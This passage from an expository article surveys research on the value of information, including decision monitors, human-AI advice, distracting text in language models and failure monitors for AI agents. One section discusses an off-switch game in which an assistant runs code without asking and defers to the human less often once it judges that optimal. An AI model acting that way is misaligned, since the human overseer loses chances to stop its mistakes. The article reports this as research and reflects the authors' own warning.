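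Some signals have zero marginal value at first, whatever the decision. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) shows that this happens when the average movement of the belief shrinks faster than the signal's strength, θ, as θ approaches zero. Otherwise, the initial marginal value is positive in at least one decision.

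### Choosing the best signal of each size

All these results fix one family of signals and increase its strength. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues for measuring the amount of information as the average of some convex divergence between posterior and prior, such as the average fall in entropy, and giving the person whichever signal of that amount best suits the decision. Value is then concave in the amount, and the first unit has positive value whenever at least two actions are worth considering.

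The proof uses a coin toss to choose between the best signal that provides 0.1 bits and the best one that provides 0.3 bits. This procedure provides 0.2 bits on average, and its value is halfway between the values of the two signals. The best signal that provides 0.2 bits is therefore worth at least that much.

For the reviewer, a monitor that checks every patch with 63.2% accuracy provides 0.032 bits per patch and is worth nothing. A full test on a random 4.5% of patches provides the same 0.032 bits per patch on average but is worth 0.0063 per patch.

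Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the person gets the least useful signal for each amount of information. With finitely many actions and states, small amounts are then worth nothing at almost every prior. So the disagreement with Radner and Stiglitz is about which signals a buyer can choose. A team that can only tune one detector may have to improve it through a range where the improvements gain nothing, but if the team can divide a budget between patches as it likes, it can avoid that range.

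### Two monitors that are worthless alone

Suppose the reviewer has two monitors, each 60% accurate on both kinds of patch, whose errors are independent once the patch's state is given. An alarm from one raises the probability of a fault to 0.273, which is too low for the reviewer to hold the patch, so each monitor is worth nothing by itself. Two alarms together raise it to 0.36, and the reviewer holds the patch. In a thousand patches, both monitors alarm on 72 faulty patches and 128 sound ones, so the pair is worth 0.7 × 72 − 0.3 × 128 = 12, or 0.012 per patch.

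Monitors A and B, by contrast, are each worth less when added to the other than alone. If their errors are independent, they are worth 0.100 together. A is worth 0.088 alone but adds only 0.032 to B, and B is worth 0.068 alone but adds only 0.012 to A.

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, define the terms for every decision at once. Two signals are complements if, in all decision problems, each becomes more valuable when the other is available, and substitutes if each becomes less valuable. They show that one can test for this by comparing two auxiliary signals in Blackwell's order. A suitable pair is easy to build with coin tosses. One coin toss gives a person either both signals or neither, and the other gives them one signal or the other. The first is at least as valuable as the second exactly when

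$$V(\text{both})+V(\text{neither})\;\ge\;V(\text{first})+V(\text{second}),$$

where V is the best expected payoff. Rearranging this shows that each signal adds at least as much beside the other as it does alone.

Few pairs of signals meet this definition. The two 60% monitors raise each other's value for the original reviewer, but a reviewer with the same prior and a threshold of 0.2 would be undecided. For this second reviewer, one monitor is worth 0.032 and the two together are also worth 0.032, because a second alarm only confirms the choice the reviewer would make after the first. The monitors are therefore neither complements nor substitutes in general. In every decision, an encrypted message and its key are complements, and two printouts of the same report are substitutes.

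### What people and AI models add to each other

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, treat a person's judgment and an AI model's prediction as signals for the same decision. To measure what the model adds, they take the best expected payoff from using both signals and subtract the best expected payoff from using the judgment alone. Subtracting the best expected payoff from the prediction alone instead gives what the person adds. These payoffs assume ideal use of the signals, so each difference is the most that the model or the person could add, and a badly calibrated person still gets credit for any information in their answers.

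They applied this to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using blood tests to establish which patients had cardiac dysfunction. Five image models, tested on 12,229 X-rays, each supplied at least 20% of the total available value beyond what the radiologists' reports contained. The reports also added value to every model. One model was better than the other four at every threshold they tried, so a hospital could choose it without first agreeing on the payoffs. These figures probably understate what the radiologists knew, because a program had reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain".

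In a study of fake videos with 5,524 participants, the model's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, compared with about 15% for people's own judgments. After people saw the predictions, their judgments still contained only 30%. Among simple features of the videos, knowing whether a face flickered would have added more value to people's judgments than to the model's predictions, while knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin would have added more to the model's predictions.

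A large potential gain is useful only if people realise some of it. Guo and colleagues looked at data from 1,088 people who made yes-or-no judgments in four tasks, before and after seeing an AI's advice:

| Task | Most the AI could add | Actual fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

Four tasks are too few to give much support to the paper's conclusion that the measure predicts the improvement. The two tasks with the most to gain improved most, but of the other two, the one with less to gain improved more.

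Their experiment on house prices is better evidence. They recruited 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses and then revised the guesses after seeing a model's prediction. People saw six features of each house, but two were unnamed and had rescaled values, which made them hard to interpret. One model used all six features, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, but the first gave people more new information. It reduced their average percentage error by 6.27 points, compared with 5.65 for the second. The difference is small but in the predicted direction, and comparing the models' accuracy would not have revealed it.

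A low figure doesn't show that a person used the information in question. Guo and colleagues point out that the person may have had another source that served equally well.

### New actions

Adding an action can never reduce the reviewer's best expected payoff, but it can reduce the value of a monitor. Suppose the reviewer can now release a patch to a small trial group. Compared with shipping to everyone, the trial gains 0.4 if the patch is faulty and loses 0.05 if it is sound. The trial is the best action when the probability of a fault is between 0.11 and 0.45, so at the prior of 0.2 a reviewer without a monitor runs the trial, with an expected payoff of 0.04. With monitor A, the reviewer still holds after an alarm and ships after a quiet result. The expected payoff with the monitor is still 0.088, so the monitor's value falls from 0.088 to 0.048.

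A different action has the opposite effect. Suppose the reviewer can hold the patch and also withdraw the agent's other recent work, which gains 0.9 if the patch is faulty and loses 1.1 if it is sound. This action is best only when the probability of a fault is above 0.8. An alarm from Monitor B puts the probability above that level, so B's value rises from 0.068 to 0.081, while A's stays at 0.088 because its alarms don't raise the probability that far. The value of perfect information rises from 0.14 to 0.18.

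Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the general rule. Let V be the best expected payoff at each belief before a change to the decision, and V̂ the same thing afterwards. Every signal is at least as valuable as before, at every prior, if and only if V̂ − V is convex. To see why, write D for this difference. The change in the value of a signal is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,D(p_x)-D(q).$$

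If D is convex, a signal's value is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. If D isn't convex, its graph at some belief lies above a straight line joining two other points on the graph. A signal that moves the belief from there to the belief at one or the other of those points has negative value.

For a single new action, the condition is that the action is best at some beliefs and that all of those beliefs previously had the same best action. Whitmeyer calls such an action "refining". Withdrawing the agent's other work is refining because it is best only at beliefs where the reviewer would previously have held the patch. The trial release is not refining because it replaces shipping at some beliefs and holding at others.

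In Whitmeyer's example, an insurer decides which treatments to cover for an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. Covering surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced, makes every test at least as valuable as it was before. Covering gentle exercises, however, makes a test worthless if it shifts the doctor's belief only slightly, because the exercises are a reasonable compromise when the doctor is unsure.

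An action that isn't refining can still raise the value of some signals. If only 10% of patches are faulty, a 60% accurate monitor is worth nothing to a reviewer who can only ship or hold. Adding the trial release raises the monitor's value to 0.006, because an alarm is then enough to justify a trial.

Removing actions almost never makes all information more valuable. If the reviewer loses an action that was best at some beliefs and keeps another that was best at others, some signal loses value at some prior. For example, every monitor is worthless if the reviewer can't hold. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number above 1, or facing the same decision more often, raises the value of every useful signal because the thresholds stay the same.

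Whitmeyer assumes that the cost of a signal depends on how far it spreads the posteriors. Under this assumption, someone who comes to value information more will also buy more of it when there are two states. With three or more states, the person may instead switch to a signal that Blackwell's order can't compare with the old one.

### Testing signals one at a time

A team that tested each of the 60% monitors alone would find that each has a value of zero. If it dropped both, it would lose 0.012 per patch, or 120 over ten thousand patches. A signal with no value on its own may therefore still be worth keeping if the reviewer could combine it with others.

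Removing signals one at a time from the full set can also go wrong. Two copies of monitor A with independent errors are worth 0.0888 together and one alone is worth 0.0880, so removing either one loses only 0.0008. A team that measured both losses first and then removed both copies would lose the full 0.0888, so it has to measure again after each removal.

Guo and colleagues suggest giving each signal its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what the signal adds over every possible order of introducing the signals. Each of the 60% monitors then gets 0.006. The calculation needs the value of every combination of signals, and ten signals have over a thousand combinations. Guo and colleagues also offer a faster method, which adds whichever signal gains most at each step. It ranks the signals in the same order as the Shapley value if returns diminish, but the two monitors violate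 that condition because they are worthless alone and valuable together. The faster method would arbitrarily pick one monitor to add first and score it zero, then give the other 0.012.

Sometimes a team can rule out a whole group of monitors without testing the combinations. When errors are independent, likelihood ratios multiply, and the original reviewer holds a patch only if the product is above 12/7 (about 1.71). Suppose each monitor's alarm is 1.2 times as likely on a faulty patch as on a sound one. Two monitors can then give a ratio of at most 1.44, when both raise alarms, so the reviewer can drop both if there is nothing else to combine them with. Three alarms from three such monitors would give 1.728, just enough to make the reviewer hold the patch.

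## When better information fails to help

A free signal can't lower the expected payoff of someone who updates by Bayes' rule, maximises expected payoff and acts alone. If any of these conditions fails, even an accurate signal can do harm. The user may misread the signal or have preferences that the proof doesn't cover. A new source may lead people to give up a better one, leaving them with less information overall. Other people may also change their behaviour in response to what the user knows. These cases don't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which compares what a single person could gain from each signal by using it optimally.

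### Misreading a signal

The weak monitor that alarms on 40% of faulty patches and 30% of sound ones has no value to a Bayesian reviewer, who ships the patch whether or not the monitor alarms. A reviewer who overreacts to an alarm and puts the probability of a fault at 0.35 instead of 0.25 will hold the patch. In a thousand patches, the monitor alarms on 80 faulty ones and 240 sound ones. Holding them all gains 56 on the faulty patches and loses 72 on the sound ones, so the monitor leaves this reviewer worse off by 0.016 per patch.

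Underreaction is safer than overreaction. A reviewer who revises their estimate only half as far as Bayes' rule requires will sometimes ship a patch they should hold, but will never hold one they should ship, so no monitor can leave them worse off than having none. Improving a monitor can still reduce their gain. Suppose monitor A starts to grade its 240 alarms per thousand patches. It marks 100 amber, of which 35 are for faulty patches, and 140 red, of which 125 are for faulty patches. An amber alarm means a 35% chance of a fault, but the reviewer raises their estimate only to 27.5% and ships the patch. Their gain falls from 0.088 to 0.083 per patch. A Bayesian holds the patch after either grade and still gains 0.088.

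In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) considers people who distort the correct posterior in some fixed way, whatever signal produced it. Of these rules, Bayes' rule is the only one under which a better signal never does harm and always helps in at least one decision. For someone who overreacts, the loss from a signal has no upper limit in some decisions.

The original result can still be defended, because these losses come from the response to the signal. Anyone who read the weak monitor correctly would lose nothing. But people who misread a signal may not notice the harm. The overreacting reviewer thinks each of the weak monitor's alarms gains 0.05, and would pay for the monitor.

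### Counting the same evidence twice

The pair of 60% accurate monitors gained 0.012 per patch only because their errors were independent. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, two alarms provide no more evidence than one, and the probability of a fault after both is 0.273 instead of 0.36. A reviewer who treats the monitors as independent will hold 120 faulty patches and 320 sound ones in every thousand, and lose 0.012 per patch.

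Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study what it does to people who receive advice from an AI model. In their framework, the person and the model each estimate a number by averaging some clues, and the loss is the squared error. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. Write τ₀, τ_H and τ_A for the precision (one divided by the variance) of the prior, the person's average and the model's average, and T for their sum. Someone who treats the model's estimate as independent has an expected loss of

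$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

Suppose the person has eight clues and the model has four, three of which the person also has, so the overlap is 3/4. If the prior and the person's average both have precision 1, the model's precision is 0.5.

| | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 |
| Person with the model's estimate, used optimally | 0.489 |
| Person with the model's estimate, treated as independent | 0.520 |

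The model's estimate contains information worth 0.011, but the person loses 0.031 by giving it a weight of 20% instead of the best weight, about 8.5%. Amin and colleagues prove that for every loss that is a Bregman divergence, the benefit of advice is likewise the value of its information minus the average divergence between the best action and the action the person takes.

If the overlap is less than half, advice helps even a person who neglects the overlap. Above half, advice helps such a person only if the model's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). In the example this limit is 1, so the advice helps only if the model is more precise than the person. A model that precise does better alone than the person does with its advice, although a person who allowed for the overlap could still improve on the model.

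Amin and colleagues conclude that using the model alone eventually becomes the best choice as AI improves. This conclusion depends on people never learning to correct for the overlap. They cite experiments in which people neglect correlation, but they don't test their theoretical thresholds on people. They suggest training models to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

### Language models and irrelevant text

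Text unrelated to a question can make language models less accurate. It wouldn't change a Bayesian's beliefs, because it is equally likely whatever the answer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting text to 11 sets of tasks. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history. With misleading text written to resemble the task, it fell to 48.0.

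Some newer models are much steadier on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark. But accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, and these changes partly cancel in the average. On the tenth of questions with the largest drops, accuracy fell by up to 12.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 53.2 points for Mistral Large 3, after subtracting an estimate of what chance alone would produce. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on a benchmark of science questions. Even a gain is a sign that something is wrong, because the made-up words contain no information about the answers.

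Zhang and colleagues ran these tests with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and found that more reasoning partly reduced the instability. Lee and colleagues, however, found that accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. The results may differ because a model can reason about meaningful distractors but not about made-up words.

Irrelevant text can lower a language model's accuracy because of how the model processes it. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" weakens small models' support for "Berlin". They then stopped about ten attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, from reading the added words. The models regained 57% of the accuracy they had lost to irrelevant text across four tasks, and kept most of the benefit of helpful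 text. Training can also help. In a test described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents cut a model's scores by 30–40%, but by only 10% after the developers trained it on examples with irrelevant context.

One reply is that Good's proof doesn't apply to a reader with limited capacity, because extra text uses up some of that capacity. Such a reader has a good reason to filter the text first or to refuse some of it.

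### Advice that replaces a person's own enquiry

A signal can also make decisions worse even when everyone reads it correctly. When a full test costs 0.05, the reviewer tests every patch without a monitor, but only those that raise an alarm when monitor A is running. The monitor misses 40 faulty patches in a thousand, and these then go out untested.

| Per patch | Payoff of the final action | Cost of testing | Net payoff |
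|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| Monitor A | 0.112 | 0.012 | 0.100 |

The reviewer gains 0.01 per patch overall, but the decisions are worse. That matters to the software's users, who suffer from breakdowns and don't pay for tests.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives a general criterion for when advice can lower the quality of decisions. For each belief, let G be the expected payoff of the final action when the person makes whatever further enquiries are worth their cost, without subtracting that cost. If G is convex, no advice can lower the quality of decisions, by Jensen's inequality. If G isn't convex, some advice with just two possible observations lowers it at some prior. The reviewer's G isn't convex because it jumps from 0 to 0.05 at a probability of 0.071, where testing becomes worthwhile.

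Chen and colleagues assume that the cost of an enquiry equals the expected reduction in some concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. They prove that advice then never lowers the quality of decisions when there are only two states. Their result does not cover the reviewer's test, which costs the same however sure the reviewer already is.

With three states, advice can do harm even under their assumption. In their example, 30% of patients are at low risk and gain 1 from a treatment, 60% have a condition that makes it harmful and lose 3, and 10% are severely ill and gain 3. A doctor without AI investigates before deciding, and treats 44% of the low-risk patients, 1% of those it would harm and 86% of the severely ill. These decisions are worth 0.364 per patient before subtracting 0.244 for the investigation.

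An AI model then identifies every severely ill patient. The doctor treats them all and stops investigating the others, because further investigation would no longer raise the doctor's net payoff. The decisions are worth only 0.300, because no low-risk patient gets the treatment, but the doctor's net payoff still rises from 0.120 to 0.300. More informative advice doesn't always help either. Whenever harmful advice exists, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which the quality of decisions first falls and then rises.

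Blackwell's order gives the right answer here if applied to everything the person learns. Monitor A followed by a test of its alarms is a garbling of a full test on every patch, so decisions based on it can't be better than decisions based on the full test.

Chen and colleagues also find a case, with a different measure of uncertainty, in which advice lowers the net payoff too, from 0.629 to 0.496. This does not contradict Good's result, because the advice also raises the average cost of the enquiries that the person would otherwise have made. Someone who could ignore the advice and enquire at the original cost would lose nothing.

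### Refusing free evidence

Some people have preferences that Good's proof doesn't cover. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes instead of maximising expected payoff. In Buchak's theory, a person values an option by starting from its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use the square of that probability.

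Suppose a breakdown loses 1 and a delay loses 0.3. At a 20% risk of a fault, the cautious reviewer values shipping at −1 + 0.8² = −0.36, and so holds every patch for a certain loss of 0.3. Now someone offers them one of the 60% accurate monitors for free. After a quiet result the risk is 14.3%, shipping is worth −0.265, and the reviewer would ship. Before using the monitor, the reviewer can foresee a breakdown on 8% of patches, a delay on 44% and no loss on 48%. The value of this prospect is

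$$-1 + 0.92^2\times 0.7 + 0.48^2\times 0.3 = -0.338.$$

This is worse than −0.3, so the reviewer turns the monitor down.

Aversion to ambiguity, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, can have the same effect. For example, a perfect test might mark a patch red or green when nobody knows which colour means "faulty" or how likely each meaning is. An extreme pessimist judges each action by the worst probability that could be right. Before seeing the result, they know that the risk is 20%, so they ship and expect to lose 0.2. After seeing either colour, they think the risk could be anything from 0 to 100%, so they hold the patch and lose 0.3, which is 0.1 more than they expected to lose without the test.

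Information can also have negative value for people with less extreme attitudes. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show this in *Value of Partial Information* for people who know only part of how a signal works. They cite a 2023 experiment in which most of the ambiguity-averse subjects behaved as if information had negative value.

Both reviewers could avoid the loss by committing in advance, the cautious one to hold the patch and the pessimist to ship it, whatever the result. Whitmeyer cites a proof by Li and Zhou that Blackwell's order holds for almost all ambiguity-averse people if they can commit to their actions beforehand. Some defenders of expected payoff treat the refusal of free evidence as a reason to reject these preferences, but Buchak accepts that the refusal can be rational. They disagree about whether a reasonable person can prefer one plan now while knowing that they will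 prefer another after the observation.

### When other people know too

Information can also change what other people are willing to do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described such a case in 1971. Suppose two farmers know that a storm will destroy one of their crops, with equal chances for each. Both dislike risk, so they agree to insure each other by sharing whatever survives. If a perfect forecast names the unlucky farm before they sign, the other farmer will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each farmer would therefore face an even chance of losing everything, and both would prefer that nobody published it. Neither can escape the harm by ignoring the forecast, because the other farmer will act on it. Good's proof assumes that the same options remain available, but the forecast removes the option of insurance.

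### A shared goal and an off switch

The Hirshleifer effect depends on a conflict of interest. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a human and an AI assistant who want the same thing but see different parts of the situation. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait, without penalty, for the human to approve the action or switch it off.

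In one of their examples, the assistant has some code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is type A or type B, while the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code pays 0. Running it pays:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 2, the human should approve. If it is a 1, running the code loses 0.5 on average for type A and 1 for type B, so the human should refuse. The assistant does best by always waiting, and the pair's expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

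If the human now sees the whole version number and the assistant still always waits, the human approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for an expected payoff of 7/6. The pair can do better if the assistant runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The human then refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. The code runs in every case except the one that loses 5, and the expected payoff is 8/6, or 4/3. The human's better information has raised the payoff by a third, but the assistant now defers to the human half as often.

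Garber and colleagues prove that better information never lowers the pair's payoff if both play optimally. But it can make the assistant defer either more or less, and in another of their examples the assistant defers less when it is the one that knows less. A loss of deference is harmless if the payoffs include everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may leave something out, in which case an assistant that asks less often gives the human fewer chances to stop a mistake.

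"Better information" needs a careful definition when there are two players. Suppose an action gains 2 if two coins differ and loses 1 if they match. If each player sees one coin, the most they can gain on average is 3/4. If the human learns only whether the coins differ, and the assistant learns nothing, they gain 1 on average. The second arrangement is a garbling of the two players' combined observations, yet it is worth more because it draws on both coins, and each player had seen only one. Garber and colleagues' theorem therefore excludes garblings that combine the players' observations.

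The theorem also requires the human to learn from the fact that the assistant has asked. Garber and colleagues show that a human who ignores this can do worse with better information. Suppose the two payoffs for version 1.1 are swapped, so that type A gains 3 and type B loses 2. The assistant's best plan is then to run type A at once and ask about type B. A human who sees only the first digit refuses whenever it is a 1, and the pair gets 5/3. A human who sees version 1.1 in full, but forgets that the assistant asks only about type B, approves because the average of +3 and −2 is positive, and the pair's payoff falls to 4/3. A human who remembered would refuse, and the pair would still get 5/3.

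## Alarms on AI agents: detection accuracy against the value of responding

The reviewer's monitors checked finished patches, and the payoff from holding a patch depended only on whether it was faulty. A monitor can also watch an agent while it works and raise an alarm if the run seems likely to fail. The operator can then restart the run, undo the last step, warn the agent or hand the task to a stronger model. The operator's gain depends on whether the run would otherwise fail and how well the chosen response would work, both of which are unknown.

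Suppose two runs each have an 80% chance of failing. In one, the agent is editing the wrong file, and a restart would probably fix that. In the other, the task needs a password nobody has supplied, so a restart would fail too. A monitor that scores both runs at 80% is accurate, but the operator should restart only the first.

### An alarm that triggers a restart

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate the gain from an alarm when the response is a clean restart. For one agent on one task, q is the probability that the run succeeds if left alone, and p is the probability that a fresh run would succeed within the remaining budget. The monitor alarms on a share τ of the runs that would fail and a share φ of the runs that would succeed.

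A true alarm occurs with probability (1 − q)τ, and the restart turns a certain failure into a success with probability p. A false alarm occurs with probability qφ, and the restart turns a certain success into a failure with probability 1 − p. Restarting after every alarm therefore changes the success rate by

$$G = (1-q)\,\tau\,p \;-\; q\,\varphi\,(1-p).$$

This assumes that the fresh run starts from the original state, that its outcome is independent of the old run's, and that monitoring uses none of the budget.

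Suppose half of all runs succeed if left alone, and the monitor has τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1. It classifies 90% of runs correctly, regardless of how often fresh runs succeed, and G = 0.5p − 0.05. If fresh runs never succeed, the alarms lower the success rate by 5 percentage points. If fresh runs succeed 10% of the time, the alarms do not change the success rate, and if fresh runs succeed 80% of the time, the alarms raise it by 35 points.

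Rearranging the formula shows that G is positive when

$$p > \frac{q\varphi}{(1-q)\tau+q\varphi}.$$

The right side is the probability that a run with an alarm would have succeeded anyway. So the operator should restart when a fresh run is more likely to succeed than the run it replaces.

G compares the alarms with leaving every run alone, so some of its 35 points don't depend on the monitor. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the best default is to restart every run, which alone gains 30 points. The monitor adds the other 5, and a perfect alarm would add 10 by Jain and Vedam's formula. The monitor's value peaks at 20 points when p is 0.5. It is zero when p is below 0.1 or above 0.9, because the best action is then the same with or without an alarm.

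### Monitors that recognise hard tasks

Researchers often report areas under the ROC curve (AUCs) of 0.85 to 0.94 for monitors that predict an agent's failure. The AUC is the chance that a failing run gets a higher score than a successful one, and these figures mostly compare runs of different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one task nine times out of ten and the other once out of ten. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate, using nothing from the run itself, has an AUC of 0.9 over all 20 runs but only 0.5 within either task.

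In a set of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUC of 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. Monitors that read the runs had within-task AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, but they did better later in a run and with weaker agents.

If a monitor can't distinguish failing from successful runs of the same task, then τ = φ and G reduces to τ(p − q). The operator would gain just as much by restarting the same share of runs at random.

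Knowing which tasks are hard can help a team decide where to use its computing budget. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs. With a budget of 2 million tokens, the units of text that models process, one agent solved 162 tasks when it favoured those with high expected success per token, and 53 when it took tasks in turn. In a similar test with another agent, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs early gave slightly worse results, though the difference could have been due to chance. Stopping runs early helped only when the monitor's AUC within tasks reached 0.84 with a large budget or 0.93 with a smaller one. The replay supplied each task's average token use in advance, so the gains from choosing among new tasks would probably be smaller.

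A simple shortcut can also score well at naming the step where a run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. The score was high because of how people had labelled the runs. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

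### Rescued runs and disrupted runs

A warning or an undone step doesn't start the run again, so p doesn't describe its effect. One can instead compare results with and without the intervention. Let R be the share of would-be failures that the intervention turns into successes, and D the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. Then

$$G = (1-q)R - qD,$$

which is positive when the failure rate, 1 − q, is above D/(R + D). A clean restart is the special case in which R = τp and D = φ(1 − p).

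In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail. Its AUC on new tasks was 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to about 38% even with the least harmful version of the intervention. Another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70% with its least harmful version.

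Interrupting the agent seems to have caused most of the harm. A third agent, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded on 57% of the questions without interventions and 51% with them. With equally frequent interventions at random moments, it succeeded on 49%. Nearly all of the lost successes came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent had been about to answer correctly.

Interventions did help Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which it nearly always failed. In a 50-task pilot, the researchers estimated that interventions rescued 12% of failures and disrupted 56% of successes, so they should help if the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The failure rate was 89%. On the full set of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot correctly predicted that interventions would help, but its estimate of disruption rests on few runs because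 the agent rarely succeeded. The researchers warn that pilot results from one kind of task may not apply to another.

With a perfect failure detector, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always keeping the better answer would have added 7 to 11 points, because the second run can't disrupt the first.

A better response can gain more from the same alarms. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, stopped coding agents after an alarm and tried two kinds of restart. One began from scratch. The other also offered the new run the code edits from the stopped run, which it could inspect, use or ignore. One agent solved 66.6% of its tasks without alarms. Their figures imply that in a thousand of its runs, the alarms would stop 228 that were going to fail and 160 that were going to succeed:

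| Per 1,000 runs | Failures rescued | Successes disrupted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| Restart with earlier edits on offer | 66 | 14 | 52 |

Offering the edits raised the gain from 0.2 to 5.2 points. Compared with running each task once, offering the edits used 44% more tokens and restarting from scratch used 18% more.

These figures also show why Jain and Vedam apply their formula to one task at a time. A restart from scratch succeeded for only 20% of the stopped runs that were going to fail, but for 72% of those that were going to succeed. Runs that fail tend to come from hard tasks, which are still hard for the new run. Using the average success rate of fresh runs as p would therefore overestimate the benefit of restarting.

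### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Stopping a failing run early can also save time. For example, a robot that has dropped a block out of reach may keep trying until its time runs out, and resetting it early lets it start again sooner. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate how many false alarms such a robot can tolerate if it makes repeated attempts until it completes the task.

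Count costs in resets, and let c be the cost of one step. A failing run ends at step T_f and needs a reset anyway, so an alarm at step t_d saves c(T_f − t_d). A false alarm at step t_a interrupts a run that would have finished at step T_s. It adds a reset and the expected cost C of completing the task from a fresh start, but saves the c(T_s − t_a) that the old run still had to spend. The alarms break even when

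$$(1-q)\,\tau\,c\,(T_f-t_d) \;=\; q\,\varphi^*\,\big[\,1+C-c\,(T_s-t_a)\,\big],$$

so the highest false-alarm rate the robot can afford is

$$\varphi^* = \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{\tau\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1+C-c\,(T_s-t_a)}.$$

In one set of simulated tasks, the robot failed 13.7% of the time. A monitor that tracked how long the robot's hand had been nearly still caught 88% of the failures, at step 133 of 220 on average. The researchers set c so that a typical successful run counted as a loss of a tenth of a reset. With that setting, a true alarm saved 0.09 resets and a false alarm lost 1.24.

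Responding to the monitor's alarms would therefore be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms on fewer than 1.01% of successful runs, but it raised them on 7.25%. Responding increased the loss per completed task by the equivalent of 0.084 resets compared with never intervening. Even for a monitor that identified every failure at the first step, the limit on false alarms would be only about 3%.

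The limit is so low because the study assigns a high cost to resets. Restarting a coding agent costs almost nothing, so a false alarm loses little beyond the interrupted work, and a higher rate of false alarms is acceptable. The study's main monitor still produced a net loss, though a smaller one, when a reset cost twice as much as a typical successful run.

To see what other responses could achieve, the researchers saved the simulator's state throughout 1,562 runs, then restored those states and let the robot continue in different ways, producing 128,340 branches. One robot model failed in 66 runs, and only 14 of those had any moment from which carrying on would have succeeded at least half the time. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also follow a fixed recovery script, in which it let go of the object if necessary, backed off and tried again. In some other conditions, the script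 made recovery less likely.

The researchers then tested 15 combinations of a monitor and a set of runs on five common measures of how accurately or how early the monitor detected failures. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 tests. None of the 15 combinations passed when the test was whether acting on the alarms led to a lower loss than never intervening.

The counts are not independent evidence, because the measures are similar and the sets of runs overlap. All the runs were simulated, and every failed run reached the 220-step limit. Counting steps therefore identified failures perfectly once a run was over, which made some of the detection tests easy to pass. In a separate analysis, one type of monitor did lower the cost slightly when 34% of runs failed.

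The choice of response mattered here too, since using the recovery script after an alarm instead of a reset cut the extra loss by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, the main sets of runs did not show that any monitor was better than none.

### What a failure score leaves out

A failure score reduces everything in a run's log to one number. Jain and Vedam give a formula for what a choice between two actions loses through any such summary. Let Δ be the gain in expected payoff from restarting instead of continuing, given the full log. With the full log, the operator restarts when Δ is positive. With only the summary, the operator has to go by the average of Δ over all logs that share that summary. The expected loss is

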